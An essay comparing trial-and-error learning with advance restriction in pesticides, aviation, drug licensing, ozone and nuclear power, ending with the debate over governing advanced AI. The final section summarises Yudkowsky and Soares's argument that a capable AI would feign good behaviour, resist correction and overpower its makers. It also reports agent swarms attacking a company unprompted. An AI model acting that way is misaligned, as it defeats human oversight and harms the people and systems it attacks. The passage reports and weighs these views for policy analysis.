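Fruit growers acted fairly quickly to protect bees from their sprays because they needed the bees for pollination. Entomologists put netting around a tree and its bees, sprayed as usual and found that most of the bees died. Growers soon took the advice to spray later. They were slower to deal with arsenic in the soil, because spraying increased harvests at once while the damage built up over decades. Early tests gave conflicting results, and the reassuring ones got more publicity. By the 1920s some orchards had more than forty times the natural level of arsenic, and growers struggled to keep young trees alive.

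The response to arsenic on fruit shows how much a correction can depend on who complains. The US Department of Agriculture spent about ten years trying to educate growers, with little success. Then a British family fell ill after eating American apples, British newspapers printed nearly a thousand articles and cartoons about it, and the British government threatened an embargo. Exporters cleaned up their fruit, but fruit sold to Americans, who had a weaker watchdog in Lindblom's terms, improved more slowly. Under pressure from farmers, Congress tolerated higher residues than Britain did.

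Farmers had wanted an insecticide as effective as arsenic but less poisonous, and DDT seemed to meet that need. Persuasive evidence against it took about 25 years to accumulate. By the late 1950s the average person carried 5 to 7 parts per million of DDT, and one worker in an insecticide plant had 648.

Later corrections were faster when the victims were few and plainly ill. In 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency approved the pesticide leptophos for use on lettuce and tomatoes, despite evidence that it damaged nerves. After the press reported that workers at the Texas factory that made it had developed severe nervous disorders, the agency quickly withdrew its approval.

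By the 1980s most Americans faced less danger from pesticides in food than a generation earlier. Residues of DDT and similar pesticides had come close to the official limit in 1970, whereas the expected intake of malathion, a newer insecticide, was less than 1 per cent of its limit. Many of the newer chemicals break down sooner but are more immediately poisonous to the people who handle them, so some of the danger moved from consumers to farm workers. Morone and Woodhouse call the total harm substantial and doubt that trial and error would work for all of the tens of thousands of chemicals in use, of which pesticides contain only about 600.

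### Why airlines learn more easily

Airlines meet the conditions for trial and error much better than pesticide makers do. They fly a few models of aircraft millions of times a year, so even a rare fault appears sooner or later, and nobody can overlook a crash. An airline usually survives a crash and can change its practices. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, neither runs airlines nor regulates them, so it has less reason to protect anyone from blame.

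Dahlin and Baum, in *My Accident or Yours?*, identify four ways organisations learn from failures. They can analyse their own accidents or imitate how others responded to theirs. They can also adopt an outside investigator's recommendations after a particular accident, or follow new rules based on patterns that investigators find across many accidents. The last two depend on an independent body and let an organisation learn from others' accidents.

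Airlines also learn from accidents that almost happened. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and air traffic controllers, and the aviation regulator usually does not punish people who promptly report an unintentional violation. Employees who expect blame hide their mistakes, yet few organisations are this forgiving. Bennett and Snyder quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame. The executives usually said 2 to 5 per cent, but admitted that they treated 70 to 90 per cent as blameworthy.

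Even airlines do not always act on the information they have. Investigators of the 2000 Air France Concorde crash found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them.

### Accidents that learning may not remove

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems would keep having serious accidents no matter how well people ran them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after studying Three Mile Island, he described these systems as complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody expected, and "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A large reactor has both properties. A university is complex too, but staff usually have time to correct a mistake in its timetable.

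A plant with 1,000 components has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and 166 million sets of three. Most would do no harm, but nobody can check them all, and studying one accident may reveal little about the next. Adding a safety device creates more combinations. Perrow also argued that operators of such a plant need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but that tight coupling requires them to follow strict procedures. He doubted that an organisation could provide both.

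A group at Berkeley, including Karlene Roberts and Todd La Porte, replied by studying "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which ran hazardous systems with very few accidents. These organisations trained constantly, had people check one another's work and encouraged them to report errors. They followed strict routines in normal conditions, but in an emergency the person who knew most could take charge regardless of rank, which is a partial answer to the conflict Perrow described.

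The group chose organisations with good records, which weakens its research because others may have had the same habits and still had a disaster. Navies can also afford far more training than most companies. Perrow's theory is hard to refute because he expected such accidents to be rare, so a long period without one is consistent with it.

Haunschild and Sullivan's results give some support to each side. Airlines that had accidents with a particular combination of two or three causes were no less likely to have another accident with the same combination, as Perrow might expect. But airlines whose accidents had varied causes became safer overall, so they seem to have found underlying problems that contributed to many combinations. In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) tries to connect the two theories by arguing that organisations should systematically learn from small incidents, which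 often precede a disaster.

### Near misses and fading lessons

Organisations often take a near miss as a sign that their system works. In 2002, insulating foam broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of its booster rockets. NASA did little to follow this up because the mission succeeded, according to *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010). A few months later, foam struck Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard. Investigators then recommended 29 changes. If each foam strike had a 5 per cent chance of destroying a shuttle, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance of ten strikes in a row without disaster, and by then managers might think foam was harmless.

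Three Mile Island also had a precursor. In 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators made a similar mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered little damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to give operators clearer instructions, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, a study of nuclear safety, notes that smaller incidents like this one have received much less attention than the major accidents, though the industry learned a great deal from some of them.

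In Madsen's data, a minor accident reduced a mine's risk of a fatal one by only 7 per cent, and the effect disappeared after a year. The effect of a fatal accident lasted only about five years. He suggested that the effects fade as people who remember the accident leave, since annual staff turnover in mining was 37 per cent. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about 10 per cent of the original workers would remain after five years. The rocket data suggest that organisations forget more slowly, retaining 89 per cent of what they learned from a failure each year. At that rate, they would still have more than half of it after five years.

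A company can also fail to apply a lesson it knows. In August 2009, two years after the Crandall Canyon mine collapse in Utah, BYU published an account of Madsen's study that quoted him as expecting a major improvement in safety. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. According to a report quoted by The Pump Handle, a public-health blog, the operator had let coal dust build up for miles, and the mine's ventilation and water sprays had failed. Mine operators had understood these dangers for generations. Safety+Health's *At least 25 dead at mine with history of safety violations* reports that the operator had received 515 citations and proposed penalties the year before. One disaster does not disprove that mines learn from experience on average, but it shows that some can change very little.

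### Who is missing from the record

Haunschild and Sullivan found that older airlines had fewer accidents. Older airlines may have learned, or dangerous airlines may go out of business before they get old. Suppose an industry starts with 50 careful airlines that have 2 accidents per 100,000 departures and 50 careless ones that have 6. If 40 of the careful airlines survive but only 10 of the careless ones, the average rate among airlines falls from 4 to 2.8, even though none of them has learned. Passengers are still safer, and Wildavsky would count the bankruptcies as part of how a market learns. But this effect depends on having several firms, so it would not improve the safety of a single firm, or of a technology that only one organisation operates.

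Researchers can study learning over several decades only in industries that lasted that long. Passenger travel by hydrogen airship ended soon after the Hindenburg burned in 1937, so it has no long record of declining accident rates.

Studies of learning can also easily leave out the dead, because they measure the accidents that did not happen later. Global Energy Monitor's *Mine Safety* cites a count of 622 American coal-mining accidents between 1839 and 2007 that each killed at least five people, or at least 3,110 in total. The true total is much higher, since the 1907 explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, alone killed 362. The count excludes miners who died in smaller accidents.

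National safety records also leave out people harmed in other countries. Morone and Woodhouse asked why there had been no catastrophe, but they studied only the United States. In 1984 a chemical used to make pesticides leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killing several thousand people and injuring nearly 200,000.

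## How well restriction in advance has worked

Supporters of anticipatory regulation want governments to prevent disasters like Bhopal instead of learning from them. Drug licensing is probably the best test of whether governments can do this. Since 1938, American companies have had to show that new medicines are safe, and economists have spent decades estimating the requirement's costs and benefits.

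### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical similar to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance but not whether it was poisonous, and no law required a safety test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the label said "elixir", a word reserved for liquids containing alcohol, and the mixture contained none.

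A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to give the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. If the agency did not object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could sell the drug.

This law kept thalidomide off the American market. A West German company started selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused severe defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. When an American company applied to sell it in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence, partly because of reports of nerve damage in adults. She had still not approved it when doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to birth defects in late 1961. West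 Germany had about 5,000 affected babies and less than a third of the American population, so equally wide use in the United States might have injured 15,000 or more.

Licensing prevented a large disaster in this case because Kelsey's questions delayed thalidomide long enough for Americans to learn from Europeans' experience, not because anyone at the FDA predicted the disaster. If every country had waited, they would have needed another way to discover the danger, and few companies then tested drugs on pregnant animals.

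Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings since 1959 on a different complaint, that companies charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. Thalidomide gave his bill the support it had lacked. The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the deadline for the FDA's decision, and gave the agency control over tests on people. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, in an article quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that such a law would have done little or nothing to prevent the original tragedy. They are right about proof of effectiveness, since thalidomide worked well as a sedative. But the control over testing did address the loose rules for experimental drugs, under which the American company had handed out thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, causing birth defects in some American babies.

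Congress passed both of these anticipatory laws only after Americans had learned from a disaster that they wanted the government to act in advance.

### The price of the 1962 amendments

Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the best-known attempt to weigh the amendments. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the amendments, Peltzman used data from the 15 years up to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model implied about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the law.

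Losing those drugs would not matter if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs, sales of those drugs would have fallen as doctors learned that they didn't work. Outside hospitals, drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 14.0 per cent of sales in their categories after one year and 13.6 per cent after four. Hospitals, which often had expert committees to choose their drugs, bought less at first but doubled the new drugs' share over the same period. He concluded that the amendments had saved patients a little money on useless drugs but deprived them of many useful ones, a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

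In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his model could not explain. Thalidomide itself had made doctors and companies more cautious, safety tests had become more sophisticated and expensive, and researchers might have already made the easiest discoveries. Grabowski and his colleagues used Britain as a comparison because these changes should have affected it too, but it did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. British companies also produced fewer new drugs relative to their research spending over the 1960s, which suggests that the amendments caused only part of the American decline.

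Peltzman may also have overestimated the amendments' effect. By his own figures, the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. In his model, this drop resulted from market conditions and a recovery would have followed. If the number would not have recovered even without the amendments, they prevented about 11 new drugs a year instead of 25.

Steady sales are also weak evidence that a drug works, because many illnesses get better on their own and doctors may credit whatever they prescribed. After 1962 the FDA had the National Academy of Sciences review the drugs approved under the old law. By 1984 the agency had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Many of these were combinations of older drugs, which Peltzman mostly left out of his estimate, so his figures may understate the waste. He also left out any injuries the amendments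 prevented, which he discussed in a separate study. Even so, the loss is hard to dismiss altogether. Grabowski and colleagues found that new drugs' share of total sales fell from 20 per cent in 1957–61 to 5.5 per cent in 1967–71, which would be surprising if only unimportant drugs had disappeared.

The FDA's reviews also delayed new drugs. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, which argues for less regulation, the average review took 7 months in 1962, 30 months in 1967 and more than 32 months at the end of the 1980s. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, provided the agency met review deadlines, and reviews became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel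 Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. Governments probably do better to hire more reviewers than to press existing reviewers to work faster.

Fast approval can bring large benefits in an emergency. Mulligan estimated in *Peltzman Revisited* that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

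Careful licensing also misses some dangers. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 after trials on several thousand people. About 20 million Americans had taken it by 2004, when its maker withdrew it after a longer trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### One standard for every disease

A useless drug can happen to look effective in a trial. Regulators usually demand enough evidence to limit the chance of this to 2.5 per cent. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked which limit would do the least harm overall for each of 25 deadly diseases.

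Their method scores each kind of mistake by how much it harms a patient. The score for withholding a drug that works is the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on deaths and disability. The score for approving a useless drug with side effects is 0.07 whatever the disease. Withholding a good drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, but for prostate cancer it is slightly less bad. The method then finds the trial size and standard of evidence that minimise the total expected harm, including harm to patients who take a bad drug during the trial or wait for a good one. The table gives some results from the 2015 working paper of the same name, by Montazerhodjat and Lo.

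| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

By these calculations, the usual threshold of 2.5 per cent is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. In the 2019 version, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer is between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent.

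The exact numbers depend on some generous assumptions. The method counts all the harm of the disease as the loss to a patient who misses an effective drug, although the drug in the model has only a small effect. This favours leniency for deadly diseases. The method also assumes that half of the drugs in trials work, in which case about 22 per cent of the pancreatic cancer drugs approved at the looser standard would be useless. If only one in ten worked, 72 per cent would be useless, and the best standard would be stricter. The main point still holds, because a dying patient with no other treatment has much less to lose from a bad drug than someone with a mild illness.

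The FDA already gives some drugs for serious diseases a faster route to approval, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in its published rules that it varies the statistical standard. According to the commentary *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the agency's guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence, still starts with designs that fix the chance of approving a useless drug.

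### What the 88 false alarms can prove

Outside medicine, the main evidence on mistaken restrictions is Hansen and Tickner's study of 88 alleged false alarms, only four of which they accepted as genuine. They collected the cases by searching the literature and interviewing people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from four publications, including a 1995 book by Wildavsky. The counts below come from their full list.

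| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The science was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| No government restricted anything | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy risked creating another danger | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

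This shows that many of the critics' favourite examples are poor ones. It does not show what share of precautionary rules are mistakes, because that would require a sample of all such rules. It also does not support the claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers. The European Environment Agency had filled its first volume of case studies with dangers that governments had missed, so nobody had counted the two kinds of error in the same way.

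The verdicts also depend on the definition of a false alarm. If half of the 32 unsettled cases turned out to be restrictions on harmless things, there would be 20 false alarms instead of four. Very expensive rules against real but tiny dangers do not count as false alarms, although such rules were one of Wildavsky's main complaints.

Only two of the four accepted false alarms involved holding a technology back. In 1977 the US government required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the way it did so was irrelevant to people. The FDA was also long reluctant to allow the irradiation of food to kill germs. In the other two cases, farmers planted extra maize in 1971 for fear of a blight, and the government vaccinated 40 million people against swine flu in 1976.

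The swine flu programme could have been less costly. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared. The committee barely discussed this idea, apparently because some officials feared distribution would take too long. The flu never came back, and the government spent more than $100 million on the programme and another $83 million on compensation for people who said the vaccine had injured them.

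A random sample avoids the bias of examples chosen by one side of the debate. For *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues listed almost 3,000 risks and drew 100 at random. They judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average they found no significant difference, though Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990. This supports Wiener and Rogers's earlier finding, based on a few selected cases, that neither is consistently more cautious. But the study measured only how strict the rules were, not whether they prevented harm.

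### The ozone layer

The best case for restriction in advance is probably the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so they warned of a large increase in skin cancer, though nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

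The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar rules. Sprays were easy to ban because cheap substitutes existed. Most other countries did not follow, and companies kept using CFCs in refrigerators, foams and solvents. In 1985, British scientists reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s, far more than any model had predicted.

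When Morone and Woodhouse published their study in 1986, no treaty limited production of the chemicals that deplete ozone. In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the chemicals by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had settled what was destroying the ozone over the Antarctic. Later amendments turned the cuts into an almost complete ban. Scientists now expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic. According to a United Nations estimate cited in slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment, action since 1987 will prevent 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataracts.

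This was only partly anticipation. People had used the chemicals for more than 40 years before anyone suspected them, and most governments acted only after the damage was visible. But scientists knew from the early theory what to look for, and the aerosol bans showed that industry could manage without the chemicals in at least one large use. Regulators also moved in the incremental way Lindblom described, starting where restriction was cheapest and tightening the rules as evidence came in.

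### Restriction that moves the harm

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down most of its nuclear plants, as the OECD notes, though it has since reopened some. Electricity companies burned more imported fuel and raised their prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that the higher prices led people to heat their homes less, causing at least 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. Their data covered cities with 28 per cent of Japan's population, so at the same rate the whole country would have had about 4,600 extra deaths. They concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident.

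That comparison depends on which deaths one counts. Hardly anyone has died from the radiation, but local authorities have attributed more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the evacuation and its aftermath, and some of those people would have had to leave anyway because of the earthquake and tsunami. Fuel prices and the value of the yen also affected electricity bills. In a separate study, Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka traced extra deaths in very hot weather to official campaigns urging people to save electricity, and a government could have run those campaigns differently. Most importantly, nobody knows how many people another accident would have hurt, and the first had just shown that some plants had inadequate defences. The estimates are good evidence that the shutdown did serious harm, but not that keeping every reactor running would have been safer.

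It can also be hard to tell whether a restriction caused the harm attributed to it. Some critics say that precaution after the Three Mile Island accident ended the construction of American reactors and so led to more burning of fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that electricity companies had already deferred 122 of 191 nuclear projects by late 1975, more than three years before the accident, as borrowing became more expensive and demand grew more slowly than expected.

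Regulators can sometimes foresee such a trade-off. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. A ban would have reduced the risk of cancer but increased the risk of botulism. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead ordered bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which hinders the formation of the cancer-causing chemicals. Within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of them.

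### Which dangers people could foresee

Foresight worked best when somebody could explain how the harm would happen and then check the explanation. A simple animal test would have shown that the 1937 elixir was poisonous. Molina and Rowland worked from known chemistry, and other scientists could test each step in a laboratory or with instruments in the atmosphere.

Predictions based on a short run of past events were much less reliable. In 1976 officials had several theories about when flu epidemics recur. All of them suggested that one was due, but they were based on a handful of earlier epidemics. Animal tests failed when the animals differed from people in a way nobody knew about. They made saccharin look more dangerous than it was, and tests on rats might have made thalidomide look safer than it was, because rats are much less sensitive to it than people. When a drug modestly increases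 the rate of a common illness, as Vioxx did with heart attacks, the increase is hard to notice until a very large number of people have taken the drug. Harm that depends on behaviour is also hard to predict. Engineers can calculate what happens when a reactor closes, but not how many elderly people will turn down the heating as a result.

Even the ozone theory was wrong about where and how quickly the worst damage would occur. The Antarctic losses came from reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds, which the models of the time left out. The theory was strong enough to justify restricting aerosol sprays that used CFCs, but measurements were needed to show that further restrictions were necessary.

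## Resilience or restriction for AI: the arguments

People who study advanced AI disagree about whether anyone can explain its worst dangers as convincingly as chemists explained the threat to the ozone layer. Some want governments to prepare for harm and correct it as it appears, while others want them to slow, license or ban the most capable systems.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for resilience in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI normal because they expect people to adopt it gradually and think people can keep control of it, as they have with other tools. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. They take their four approaches to governance from Marchant and Stevens, and agree that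 nobody can assess AI's dangers well enough in advance for risk analysis or precaution to work.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on the delay between an invention and its use where mistakes matter. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could let them onto harder roads only after they had done well on easier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI in general. If a robot stole paperclips from a shop because it had been told to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. On this view, ordinary caution leads to the staged trials that Morone and Woodhouse wanted regulators to arrange.

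Narayanan and Kapoor use a company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complicated models. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. However, these hospitals had adopted it before anybody knew how badly it worked.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes catastrophic "misalignment" as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. In such a case, an AI system would act against the intentions of its developers and users, with disastrous results. Early in 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. But the astronomers had seven years before the possible impact, and research is an adequate response to a speculative risk only if it finishes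 before the danger arrives.

### Why they expect restrictions to fail

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licences to build models, and bans on publishing a model's weights. Weights are the numbers in a model that training sets. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own computers and modify it.

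They returned to the subject in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view of AI's economic effects but thought that its unpredictable abilities justified extraordinary rules. They replied that an intervention becomes more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more it has of these features:

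- It restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, especially when a milder measure would do.
- It burdens companies whose products other people might misuse, instead of the people who misuse them.
- It bypasses the normal process of making law, for example through an emergency order.

Their practical objection is that the restrictions would not stop AI from spreading for long. Countries trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can watch for enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no such bottleneck. Its main techniques are public, and training is getting cheaper. They think nonproliferation can delay the spread by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models, then customers' access to hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. If society relies on restriction alone, one leak or one cheaper training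 method leaves it undefended. Restriction also concentrates the market, so many products may share the same flaw. In the 2000s, computer worms spread easily because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

This is a good argument against relying on restriction alone, but a weaker one against using restriction as one defence among several, because a barrier that fails after two years still provides two years of protection. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure, and say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They worry that governments will treat the barrier as a substitute for preparing.

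They also cite the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials later undid those restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible. The example favours their case because encryption mostly protects people, whereas a model that can find flaws in software is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

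### What they would pay for

To defend against cyberattacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would fund AI-assisted searches for weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and rewards for experts who report flaws. For biological weapons, they point out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these defenses. They also want early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

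Most of these measures would be worth having whatever happens to AI, but a few would not. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing open models, partly to prevent a few companies from becoming too powerful, but admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend open release cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. Some of their other defences are themselves restrictions. A law that makes DNA suppliers check every order, for example, applies before any harm occurs and burdens firms that have done nothing wrong. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to restrict the model or the other things an attacker needs.

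They are frank about why governments have not paid for more of this. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and American government does such things badly because it has accumulated so many procedures and people with a veto. Restricting an AI company may need only a presidential decision, and it is satisfying because it burdens those who created the risk.

That explanation creates a problem for their own position. If the government is too slow and divided to fund hospitals' defences, the real choice may be between restrictions that can be evaded and resilience that is underfunded. They instead compare the drawbacks of restriction as governments practise it with the benefits of resilience as governments might practise it. They answer that governments need to get better at ordinary policy in any case, and that those that don't will end up taking extraordinary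 measures that work less well.

### Learning from use

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has long defended a version of trial and error that it calls "iterative deployment". The company releases a system, sees how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* claimed that this had taught the company far more than research alone could have, and that misuse often differed from what it had feared most.

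OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) connected the policy to a belief about how AI would progress. If a world-changing AI arrived in one jump, developers could only rehearse for it and would have to treat weak systems with great caution. OpenAI had done so when it initially withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and developers would learn from each how to make the next one safe. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025), Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. He also thought the post shifted the burden of proof, so that OpenAI would release a model unless someone had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger.

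OpenAI's more recent statements are more cautious. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model that could work on one problem for a long time. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment. Use did reveal failures that testing had not, but the users were a limited group inside the company, which could switch the model off. The episode therefore supports intelligent trial and error better than it supports releasing models to the public.

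In September 2026, The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the industry's older safety policies had focused too much on finished models. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that an activity is safe enough, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman and a colleague had already proposed an international body that could slow development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. OpenAI still wants to learn from how its models are used, but it has added precautions that apply before a model is available.

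Prof serious (2026), an engineer who blogs under that name, defends a stricter preference for experience in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*. He shares Wildavsky's worry that restrictions prevent the experiments that would reduce uncertainty, and he fears that early rules will shape a technology's design long after the reason for them has gone. Instead, he wants an observatory with access to companies' data and reports of near misses, and a direct route to authorities that can quickly change a system or limit its use. Evidence from tests and near misses would let the authorities act before people get hurt. The proposal is demanding because a government would need to pass laws on access, reporting and emergency powers before it knew what the observatory would find.

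### A single attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that learning from experience will fail at the decisive moment.

1. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so they cannot choose a system's goals precisely.
2. A very capable system with different goals from its makers' would have reasons to gain resources and to stop them from changing it.
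3. It would also have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed.
4. Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to overpower them.
5. The methods then have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough, because if they fail, nobody will be in a position to correct the mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground for years, but they cannot repair the probe once it is out of reach. The argument is Bostrom's point about errors that nobody survives, applied to a particular machine. It is also a reason why smaller failures might not give adequate warning. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that countries should agree to stop. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) describe a similar statement in which MIRI calls for an international effort to halt AI development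 or regulate it strictly, and for an "off switch" that would make a halt possible.

A single attempt can succeed, as some space probes do on their first flight. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also need to show that a strong system would differ from a weak one in ways that defeat the methods developed on the weak one. They rely on the third step of their argument, that a system that behaves well because it expects punishment will pass the same tests as one that shares its makers' goals, so the makers can learn very little from good conduct in minor tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by inspecting a model's internal workings, using other AI systems to help detect it, and limiting the damage with the same defences that stop human attackers.

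The two sides also expect the transition to go differently. People may learn from serious but repairable damage if AI systems go through a long stage in which they can cause it, but probably not if that stage lasts only a few weeks.

### Amodei asks for time

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face that summer without being told to. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

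He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares all want AI development to slow down, but they disagree about how much researchers can learn from present systems. Amodei thought the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense, because studying the models of that time to understand dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models a "gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think such research cannot show how a far stronger system will behave. The research would make a ban unnecessary if Amodei is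 right, but the extra year may mainly produce false confidence if Yudkowsky and Soares are.

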